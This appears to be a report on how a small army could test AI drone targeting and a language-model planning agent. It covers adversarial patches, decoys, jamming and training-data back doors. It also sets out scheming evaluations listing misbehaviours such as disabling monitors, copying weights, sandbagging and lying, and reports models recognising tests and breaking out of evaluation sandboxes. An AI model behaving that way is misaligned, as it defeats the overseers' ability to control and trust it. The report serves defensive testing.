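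The army can respond by using the system only in conditions it has tested. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective for large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. Stating a limit like this is more useful to a buyer than reporting a high average. Shaya recommends a limit based on camera angle, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend one based on light. Either needs only a sensor reading and a cut-off. But the drone has no instrument that detects when a tank is a new type, and a limit that excludes dusk and heavy snow may exclude the hours when the opponent prefers to move.

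Software that detects unfamiliar inputs is supposed to fill that gap. It scores how much each picture or object differs from the training data, and raises a warning when the score passes a set level. Researchers usually set the level so that the software catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, then report how many familiar ones it also flags. A detector that cannot tell the two apart would flag about 95 per cent of the familiar inputs too, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains.

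A detector with a fairly good score can still be impractical. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 30 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 48 correct warnings and 285 false ones, and operators will soon stop looking at the warnings.

Published scores may also be too high. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that a standard benchmark scores only the boxes a detector draws, so a detector is not marked down for ignoring an unknown object. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures also contained familiar objects, such as people. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), a single warning level gave very different false-alarm rates for objects of different sizes, which is a problem for a drone that sees the same tank from 100 metres and from 300. Both studies used everyday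 or street pictures. The invented army should test such a detector as it would any other product, starting with the withheld vehicle type. It should not widen the drone's envelope just because the drone has such a detector.

An army that fields a system in stages expects the first months of service to reveal things that the trial did not. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, similarly calls for assessment to continue after a system enters service. The army could give the first drones to units that still have a second soldier watching the raw video, in sectors where a false report would waste an hour of a patrol's time rather than lead to the destruction of a village's houses. Whenever that soldier spots a vehicle that the system has not drawn a box around, the unit gets the recording, and another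 condition goes on the list.

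## Testing against an opponent who interferes

A tank under fresh snow and a tank under a net may be equally unfamiliar to the drone's software, but an opponent can choose the net. Suppose there are twenty ways to hide a tank, and the software finds 95 per cent of tanks hidden in nineteen of those ways but only 5 per cent of tanks hidden in the twentieth. A trial that uses each method equally often will show a detection rate of 90.5 per cent, which is accurate only for an opponent who picks methods at random. An opponent who discovers the weakness will hide every tank the twentieth way, and the rate will fall to 5 per cent.

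Opponents also keep searching for weaknesses after the trial is over. Some American precision weapons, including a guided artillery shell, worked well when they first reached Ukraine but lost accuracy as Russian forces adapted their jamming, according to confidential Ukrainian reports described in *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine*. A careful test in the first month would have measured their accuracy correctly, but the result would not have held once the jamming changed.

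### Kinds of interference

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so a drone may lose contact with its operator, its satellite navigation or both. False navigation signals can be harder to notice, because the drone keeps flying with the wrong position and may report a real tank half a kilometre from its true location. Decoys and camouflage can make the drone misidentify objects or miss them. An altered image contains a pattern calculated to make a model fail, although a person would still recognise the object. Anyone with access to the training data can corrupt it so that the model learns a mistake. A language model may also follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document, which is a danger for planning software and agents but not for this drone.

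| Interference | What the army needs to test it | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming and false navigation signals | A shielded room, or a remote range with permission to transmit | A working drone |
| Decoys and camouflage | Nets, timber, a few vehicles and a range | A working drone |
| Altered images | A printer, a published model to practise on, and probably an outside specialist | A working drone, though the weights make the search much better |
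| Corrupted training data | Machine-learning engineers and a lot of time | The weights and training data, which may still not be enough |
| Misleading text | A set of doctored documents | The same product the staff use |

Jamming tests can disrupt aircraft and telephones, so permission may take longer to get than the equipment. As a first step, the army can switch off the ground station's transmitter while the drone is in flight. This needs no jammer and shows what the drone does when it loses the link, but not how close a jammer would have to be to break the link. The army shouldn't assume that the company has already done jamming tests outdoors. Most commercial firms can't get test space that matches the conditions their products would meet in the field, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025).

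### Drones under Russian jamming

DroneXL (2025), citing Reuters, reports that the American company Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022 and that "everyone was having problems" with Russian jamming. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they lost communication and missed their targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both accounts may be true, since a drone can do well where jamming is weak.

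Helsing's HX-2 did so much worse in Ukraine than in the exercise in Lithuania that luck can't explain the gap. The drones may have been equipped differently. A German military presentation said that some of those tested in Ukraine lacked AI functions from the design, which was meant to include mid-flight navigation and guidance on the final approach, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*. Those functions matter most when a drone loses contact with its operator, and Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front did cut the link. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). The jamming may also have differed. "Under jamming" could mean one weak transmitter in an exercise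 or several strong ones near the front, so a test record should give the power, distance and frequencies.

In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a crew commander near Pokrovsk said Helsing's HX-2 was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones. He added that its software could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed, which means any wreck can act as a decoy. But a sergeant in the unit said that the company's earlier drone, the HF-1, had also done badly at first. After Helsing responded to feedback, the HF-1 hit more than half its targets in that sector.

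Drone strikes seem to succeed far more often when software can steer the drone without a radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The study is based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, and Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. When a drone no longer needs its operator, there may also be nobody checking whether its target is a decoy, so better protection against jamming can make decoys more useful to the opponent. CSIS reports that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, as long as developers keep supplying new data. Published field counts of how often decoys work against such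 software seem to be scarce, so an army has good reason to make its own.

Other units avoid jamming by using drones that trail an optical fibre. These now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. Drones that still use radio have spread from two main bands near 900 megahertz in 2023 to a range of roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. A test range with a jammer from 2023 would therefore miss much of the radio spectrum that drones now use.

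A drone can still be dangerous after it loses its link. On 2 December 2026, jamming over Kyiv blocked both satellite navigation and radio control of Russian Shahed attack drones. The drones then chose targets with their onboard systems and struck essentially "anywhere", according to the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*. The attack killed nine people. Before an army signs a contract for any armed system, it needs to know what the system will do in its first minutes without a link. For a reconnaissance drone, the worst outcome is probably landing intact beside the opponent.

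### Altered objects, in the laboratory and outdoors

Printed patterns are usually less effective in the field than on a computer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured the confidence of two common detectors.

| Detector | No pattern | Pattern added on the computer | Same pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
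| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The evidence on adversarial patches against aerial detectors is mixed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that the patch arrangement that worked best in digital tests cut the detector's score by 86 per cent but was not the most effective outdoors. The most effective outdoor arrangement still cut the score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. But Woo and Lee used an old detector and assumed the attacker knew everything about it, so their result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

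Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed patterns for the roofs of vehicles and detected no effect in their physical trial. But the trial could only rule out success rates of 13.3 per cent or more, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the printed patterns may have worked as well as the simulated ones. Shrestha and colleagues also compared each pattern with a control of the same size. Most of the apparent effect on detectors came from having any object on the vehicle, and no pattern beat its control by more than 2.6 percentage points. An opponent might therefore get most of the benefit from a plain tarpaulin.

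Studies at street level report stronger effects. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), printed patterns hid people from detectors at a high rate, with 20 attempts at each distance and angle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that patterns kept working in real driving scenes. Those cameras are much closer to their subjects than a drone at 300 metres, and a printed pattern loses its fine detail with distance. Tests described as "real-world" may also use scale models, as in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), where the cars were one twenty-fourth of full size.

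Finished products may be harder to fool than the models inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against commercial driving systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested, possibly because many of the systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. The drone's contract helps the army in a similar way, because it defines a miss as five seconds without a box. A pattern would have to keep working for that long while the drone's view of the tank changed.

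The army should therefore test jamming, nets and decoys first, and then printed patterns, always comparing each pattern with a plain sheet of the same size. It should still test the patterns because nearly all this research used published models, and the company's own model might be easier to fool.

### Choosing the opponent

Before the red team builds anything, the test unit writes a page describing what the opponent knows and what resources it has. An intelligence officer should check this page, because engineers tend to imagine an opponent who is also an engineer. The invented army's page describes an opponent that has watched the drone for a month, has captured one, and owns nets, timber and truck-mounted jammers. The opponent has a few good programmers but no access to the company's network. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors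 common models of the adversary. Several small armies that face the same opponent could share such a page even if they can't share test results.

The red team then starts with the cheapest interference that might work. An opponent will probably do the same, and if a bedsheet can defeat the software, the army would waste money studying printed patterns.

The unit's serving tank crew member knows how crews hide, but outsiders would bring fresh ideas. During the 2026 Project Flytrap exercise in Lithuania, American soldiers faced British paratroopers in simulated fights to test defences against drones (Elliott, 2026, *Counter-drone crucible*). Units there tried more than 50 industry products (Prus, *Countering drone swarms*). Borrowing a platoon from a neighbour for three days would give the invented army much of the same benefit.

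A single unit can also organise a useful trial. *Ukrainian brigade trials Serval Cube EW dome in combat-like conditions* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a brigade tested a jammer called Serval Cube in combat-like conditions, and that the jammer stopped every drone launched at it. How much this result proves depends on the number of drones launched.

### Three rounds over the forest

In this invented example, the red team has three days and €5,000 for materials. It sees the results every evening and may change anything the opponent could change. The company's engineers stay away. In each round, the drone makes 20 passes over real vehicles, and the unit counts only the boxes that reach the operator's screen.

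| Round | Interference | Real vehicles marked, of 20 | Decoys marked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 18 | No decoys |
| 1 | Five types of decoy, two of each | 17 | 4 |
| 2 | Ten decoys of the two types that worked | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | The same ten decoys, plus jamming of the video link | 9 | 5 |

If the unit had stopped after the first round, it would have reported that 40 per cent of decoys fool the software. By the second evening the figure is 90 per cent, because the red team has stopped building the kinds of decoy that didn't work. The software hasn't changed, and the red team is no better at building decoys.

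The software now marks decoys as often as it marks tanks, so its boxes don't help distinguish them. If the opponent sets out two decoys for every tank, two-thirds of the boxes on what looks like armour will be wrong. The operator may catch some of these errors by zooming in, but artillery should not fire on a box alone.

In the third round, the jammer cuts the video for 90 seconds at a time. The drone flies on, and the operator never sees the vehicles it passes. The unit also records how long the system takes to recover, which the European Defence Agency suggests as a measure of resilience. The video returns as soon as the jamming stops, but the boxes take another 40 seconds to reappear because the software restarts whenever it loses the link. At 15 metres a second, the drone crosses 600 metres of forest in that time. Counting vehicles in clear conditions would not have revealed this fault,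 which is probably easy to fix.

The company takes three weeks to stop the restart, make the drone store its boxes during jamming and send them afterwards, and retrain the model on pictures of the decoys. The unit then repeats the rounds. With jamming, boxes for 16 of the 20 vehicles now reach the operator, some late, and the boxes return within three seconds. The software marks only 2 of the 10 old decoys.

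The retrained version also marks only 15 of 20 real vehicles when there is no interference, down from 18. Twenty passes are too few to tell whether this is bad luck, so the unit runs both versions on the held-out footage. If the new version finds nine fewer of the same 100 vehicles, the retraining has probably made the software stop marking some real tanks as well as false ones. The army would then have to choose between a version that marks false tanks and one that misses real ones, or send the model back again.

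Finally, the red team gets another two days, and by the second afternoon it has a new decoy that the software marks six times out of ten. This gives the army a second figure to put before the minister, the time an opponent needs to get round a repair. It doesn't mean that the repair failed. If the opponent needs one week and the company needs three, the drone will work as tested for only one week in every four. Molloy describes both sides in Ukraine adapting in weeks, so a contract that promises a new model twice a year would leave the army behind for most of a war. It might be better to pay for faster updates, or to train operators to recognise the new decoy from a photograph the next morning.

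As with the surprise tests, the unit should not count these results toward the acceptance threshold unless the contract covers interference. The contract can reasonably specify what the drone does when it loses its link and how soon the boxes return.

### Testing without the weights

An army that has only a working drone can still test it seriously against jamming, decoys and camouflage. Every figure in the three rounds came from flying the drone and watching the screen, and access to the model's weights would not have changed any of them.

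Testers can find weaknesses to altered images without having a system's weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions, and that were made and evaluated with only black-box access. A pattern that fools a drone reveals a real weakness, but twenty failed patterns don't show that the drone is secure, because a team with the weights might still find one that succeeds.

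An opponent could end up in the same position as that team. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones because Russia can copy the hardware within weeks. Encryption slows an opponent down, but an army that loses drones every month should expect someone to extract the model eventually. The opponent would then have better access to the model than the army that bought it. The army therefore has a strong reason to persuade the company to let testers examine the weights on its premises. A week there would show the army what a well-equipped opponent could find. If the company refuses, the unit should describe its altered-image result as a lower bound on the harm an opponent could do.

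### Behaviour planted during training

Black-box testing is weakest against a back door. Someone who can add pictures to the training data, or change their labels, may be able to make the model ignore any vehicle with a certain mark but otherwise behave normally. The company that trained it might not know, because it may have bought the footage from one firm and hired another to label it.

If the mark appears by chance in one picture in a million, a tester who runs 10,000 varied pictures through the software has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and would probably dismiss a single miss as an ordinary error. Even a million pictures would leave a 37 per cent chance of never including the mark. A red team is not much more likely to find it, because it has to guess what the mark is. A good record in service is also weak evidence, since an opponent would save the mark for an attack that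 mattered.

The operator is a poor safeguard too, because when the system fails to mark a tank, the operator has nothing to check. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) makes the same point: "Oversight alone can’t catch what it can’t see." Engineers who inspect the weights and training data may find a crude back door, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the system has no back door.

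Supply-chain checks approach the problem from the other end, by asking who could have touched the model. The European Defence Agency lists several for data and models:

- A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The army can confirm that every drone runs the version the unit tested. If the model was already corrupt when the company calculated the code, the codes will match perfectly.
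- A watermark is a hidden signature that helps to show that a model is genuine. It has the same limit, since a genuine model may have learned from bad data.
- Provenance records show where the data came from and who changed the model. They can lead the army to reject footage from a doubtful source, but they won't expose a trusted employee who takes a bribe.
- Monitoring in use can reveal a sudden change in behaviour, though perhaps only after the opponent has used the back door.

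The army also has to know which parts of the drone contain learned software. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose this, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI". The invented drone might have a second model that steadies the picture or estimates position when satellite navigation fails, and nobody would think to ask who trained it.

A second model from a different source gives the army some protection that doesn't depend on the company's paperwork. Its engineers have already trained a published model on their own footage and can run it on each day's recordings. If one model has been trained to ignore vehicles with a certain mark, the same mark is unlikely to work on the other unless the two share training data. The second model finds fewer vehicles, but whenever it detects a tank that the company's software missed, someone should look at the picture. If several of those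 tanks carry the same stripe or symbol, the army can paint it on one of its own vehicles and fly the drone over that vehicle the same day to see whether the software misses it.

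## Testing language models and agents used in planning and command

The drone's software has one narrow job, and testers who know where the tanks are can mark each of its answers right or wrong. Suppose the invented army's headquarters also wants a planning agent that reads the drone's reports, looks up each unit's location and fuel, and drafts the next day's reconnaissance flights. Similar products already exist. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning, and Thunderforge, which two American regional commands are piloting for wargames and large-scale plans.

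### Many steps and no single right answer

Two good staff officers with the same reports will write different plans, and both plans may work. Testers can list what every acceptable plan must include, such as enough battery life for a drone to get home, but experienced officers have to judge the rest, and they will sometimes disagree. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different plans, and one good plan is only weak evidence that the next will be good.

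An agent also works through many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The *pⁿ* rule for a perfect trial applies too, with steps in place of runs.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

To finish a 20-step task 95 per cent of the time, the agent has to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 1,200 steps without a failure. The army could instead run 59 complete tasks without a failure, which takes about the same number of steps but doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

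They rarely are. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes the table too pessimistic. If checks caught and fixed half the errors, an agent with 95 per cent success at each step would finish 60 per cent of 20-step tasks instead of 36 per cent. But an agent may also treat an early mistake as fact. If it misreads a map reference in the third step, the drone will search the wrong valley even if the remaining 17 steps are sound.

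### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight assumptions, in four groups, that existing test methods make about the system under test and that agents weaken. The researchers collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, interviewed about a dozen experts, and then worked out what each practice assumes.

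| Group | What existing tests assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Chooses which sources to search |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed | May gain tools or further agents after the test |
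| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Carries early differences, and sometimes memories, into later steps |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Changes as its memory fills up, under the same version number |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | Reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts that passed separately will behave the same way together | Passes free text to other agents, mistakes included |
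| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Produces more decisions than one person can follow |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with an agent that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A conventional method would class both as unit reassignments and test only one of them.

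An agent with memory can come to behave differently from the version that passed testing. For example, an agent that keeps a map of ships up to date may give the next watch officer its own guesses mixed in with real sightings. Nothing prompts a retest, because nobody has altered the software.

Testing agents separately can also miss faults that appear when they are used together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which less than 3 per cent of attacks on either of two models alone succeeded, but an attacker who used both in combination got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

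In all these cases the test results may be accurate. The weak part is the argument that they apply to the system in service.

### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable for planning". They propose ten narrower claims, most of which depend on methods that are still immature.

Three measures concern what the agent may do. First, the army trusts it only for a stated role in stated conditions. Second, testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine. Third, separate software checks dangerous actions against written rules before they take effect. The invented army could adopt the first and third fairly cheaply. It might claim that the agent drafts plans for reconnaissance flights from four named sources and cannot send orders.

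Another three concern change over time. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. When staff correct a false report, the correction reaches everything the agent derived from that report, in time to be useful. The last is hard because the agent may already have copied the report into several summaries and a plan.

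The other four apply to groups of agents. Testers measure the assembled group again instead of relying on its members' results. They can also read the messages that pass between agents, trace a failure to the agent that started it, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. The evidence here is thin. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a small army should probably start with a single agent.

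Richard and colleagues didn't assess whether operators can supervise an agent, because that requires experiments with people. They used only public documents, so classified programmes may have better methods. They inferred the weaknesses by reasoning about agents, without testing any. Their study is good evidence that the usual argument has gaps, but it doesn't show how often agents fail because of them.

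### Testing for deliberate misbehaviour

A model could also fail a military by scheming, which means pursuing goals its developers or users didn't intend and hiding the fact. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (October 2025), Pistillo and Stix proposed that American defence and intelligence agencies test models for scheming before relying on them. Both work for Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests and so has a stake in the proposal. They accept that scheming in the models of the time may not have posed an imminent danger, but expect the risk to grow as agencies give models more freedom.

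Their proposal has two kinds of test. In a scheming evaluation, testers see whether the model will do any of eight things:

- disable the software that monitors it
- copy what it takes to be its own weights to another computer
- do badly on purpose
- sabotage a task
- secretly report its user to outsiders
- cheat on a score
- get into a restricted tool
- lie

In a control evaluation, a red team assumes that the model is untrustworthy and tests whether the safeguards around it, such as human approval and an off switch, would prevent harm. Control evaluations matter because a clean result from testing the model itself doesn't prove that it is safe.

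Pistillo and Stix propose that agencies run both kinds during developmental testing and repeat them in operational testing, starting with routine, unclassified work such as document processing. Before the first test, agencies would write down the acceptable failure rates, the number of tests, and the time and model access that testers need. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so the rates serve mainly to identify clearly intolerable results. They would judge a model more harshly if it schemed unprompted than if testers had given it a bad goal and pushed it. Until new rules are in place, they want agencies to put these measures into prototype contracts and withhold the production order if the model fails.

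The proposal is for American agencies, which had already hired four leading companies to develop prototypes. A foreign buyer with black-box access could carry out some of it. The buyer can leave a false administrator's password in a folder to see whether the agent uses it, test its own safeguards, and set acceptable failure rates in advance. But if the supplier hides the model's written reasoning, the buyer can't monitor that reasoning. The buyer would also struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from inability, since both produce wrong answers. It can cut its own connection to a rented model but can't shut the model down or test the supplier's safeguards.

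Pistillo and Stix also mention that a model can behave exactly as its developer intended and still work against its user, for example if the developer's privacy rules conflict with gathering intelligence. This risk may be greater for a foreign buyer. The army should include its most sensitive legitimate tasks in the trial to find out whether the model refuses them openly or quietly does them badly.

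### Language models in simulated crises

The most alarming results about military advice from language models come from simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. They never chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

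Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. The game also replaced some moves with more aggressive ones to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident.

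*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. The models could write any move and set their own aims, and they avoided war in a border crisis, both before and after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and changed two things from Payne's game, so they can't say which change mattered.

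*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and expanded them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and the framing. Eight models answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but they chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. On average, they chose one or the other in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

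All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not have seen this variation. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

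The language a model works in can also affect its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the opponent can't retaliate. In the version where the player was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, Sonnet's launch rate in the English version rose from 40 to 93 per cent. A supplier could easily add or remove such an instruction without thinking of it as a change to the model.

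GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Every run |
| Jensen and colleagues, crisis questions | Less than 2% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to launch and a question offers only one. Still, the design of the test clearly has a large effect on the result, and a supplier could quote whichever figure suited its case. None of these figures predicts how the invented army's planning agent will behave.

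There are good reasons to doubt that any of these studies is realistic. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and Touchent's game leaves out civilians. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and when they added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. None of the three studies compared the models with people playing the same scenarios. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that copied human decisions would miss how strangely people behave.

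These objections count more against using the games to predict what governments would do than against using them to look for faults in a model. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, makes much the same distinction, arguing that wargames run with language models shouldn't inform plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit, but that they are useful stress tests for models that advise on decisions. The invented army's agent will never handle nuclear weapons, but the army's staff work to deadlines every day, so they should test whether telling the agent "I need this in ten minutes" makes its plans more reckless.

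### A procedure for a buyer with black-box access

The army can test the planning agent thoroughly without its weights, if its staff officers have time to help.

1. Record the model version, its settings, its standing instructions and every connected tool, and get the supplier to keep that version available throughout the trial. Empty the agent's memory before each run.
2. Write the tasks with staff officers, using old exercises that the supplier has never seen. For each task, list what an acceptable plan must do and must never do. *WARBENCH* (2026) notes that most tests of military language models measure tactical success, so the second list should include legal limits, such as firing on a hospital.
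3. Run every task at least ten times. If a serious error occurs in 5 per cent of runs, a single run will probably miss it, and ten runs still have only a 40 per cent chance of revealing it.
4. Change the wording and details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the reports or the name of the officer asking. Run the tasks in the language the staff actually use. In some runs, hide a false instruction in one of the documents.
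5. Score the whole sequence of actions from the logs, including which reports the agent opened and what it tried to send.
6. Give the agent only the tools it needs for the task, with read-only access where possible.
7. Run the tasks again after every update to the model, instructions or tools. Repeat a few of them every week even if nobody has announced a change.

The fourth step is useful because testers don't need to know the right answer. If the planned route varies more when the officer's name is changed than it does between identical runs, something is wrong, whichever route is better.

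Suppose the army writes 30 tasks and runs each ten times. Two officers who don't know how the agent produced its plans judge 270 of the 300 acceptable, or 90 per cent. A check of the logs then rules out 39 of those 270 runs. In 24 of them, the agent never opened the latest drone reports and produced a sensible plan by luck. In the other 15, it tried to send the plan to a unit before an officer had approved it. That leaves 231 acceptable runs, or 77 per cent.

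The agent's 77 per cent average combines 18 tasks on which it succeeded in all ten runs with 12 on which it succeeded in only 51 of 120 runs. The army might use it for the first kind of work and leave the second to people. But ten successes out of ten show only that the agent succeeds at least 74 per cent of the time on that exact task, so the army should still be careful. Testing it on more tasks would give a better idea of how it handles new ones. The army should also have staff officers do some of the tasks without the agent, so that their success rate can be compared with the agent's, and mix the two sets of plans together before anyone grades them.

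Grading 300 plans at ten minutes each would take each officer 50 hours. A script can check fixed rules, such as whether the drone has enough battery life. A second language model could sort the logs, but it shouldn't decide the result. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which no model was good at judging every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

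### Containing the test

The leading laboratories have had serious trouble containing their own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Richard and colleagues cite these failures as a sign that testing practice is still largely improvised.

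The army should therefore use copies of its databases and block the agent's outside connections, instead of relying on instructions telling the agent to stay inside the test. Before the first run, an engineer should try to reach an outside website and a live military system from the agent's computer. Both attempts should fail. A rented model needs one open connection to the supplier, so the army has to limit that connection to the supplier's address and record everything that passes through it. The model may also have a web search tool that runs on the supplier's servers, where the army's firewall can't block it, so the army has to ask the supplier to switch it off.

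Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pistillo and Stix say that this makes realistic traps hard to build and that testers have to keep updating them. The army can at least avoid obvious clues, such as countries called Alpha and Beta or a folder labelled "secret passwords". It could also mix test tasks into a week of routine staff work and give them the usual spelling mistakes and missing attachments. If the agent does noticeably better on the formal test than on these hidden tasks, the army should trust the formal result less.

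### Renting a model or downloading one

If the army rents a closed model, the first and last steps of the procedure depend on the supplier, which can retire a version or change the filters around it. The supplier also sees the test tasks. A downloadable model avoids both problems, because the army keeps and runs its own copy.

Engineers who hold the weights can also switch off most of the randomness in the model's choice of words. The same request then produces nearly the same plan each time, which makes faults easier to reproduce. A small change in the request's wording may still produce a very different plan, so the fourth step of the procedure remains necessary.

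Downloadable models were somewhat less consistent than closed ones in Jensen and colleagues' study, although the study didn't make this comparison itself. The three closed models gave the same answer five times on 47, 47 and 72 per cent of the crisis prompts, while the five downloadable models did so on between 25 and 49 per cent. Those figures come from one kind of question and from versions that developers have since replaced, so they justify testing for consistency but not rejecting downloadable models.

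Governments can test downloadable models without the developer's help. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent fraudulent emails and ran harmful software. This is a serious weakness in a planning agent, which may have to read captured documents or messages that an enemy has written. The Commerce Department has an interest in American models doing well, but anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and check the results.

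A downloaded model also comes without the supplier's monitoring and filters, so the army has to build its own and include them in the trial. The army should run the rented and downloaded models through the same 30 tasks with the same tools. If the rented model completes 26 tasks reliably and the downloaded one 22, the headquarters can look at the four extra tasks and decide whether they justify depending on a company that may change or withdraw its model during a war.

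## Testing the operators together with the system

An operator decides which boxes to report, so the army's main claim about the drone is about a trained team using the software. Officials tend to treat that operator as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, which is justified only if tests show that operators catch them.

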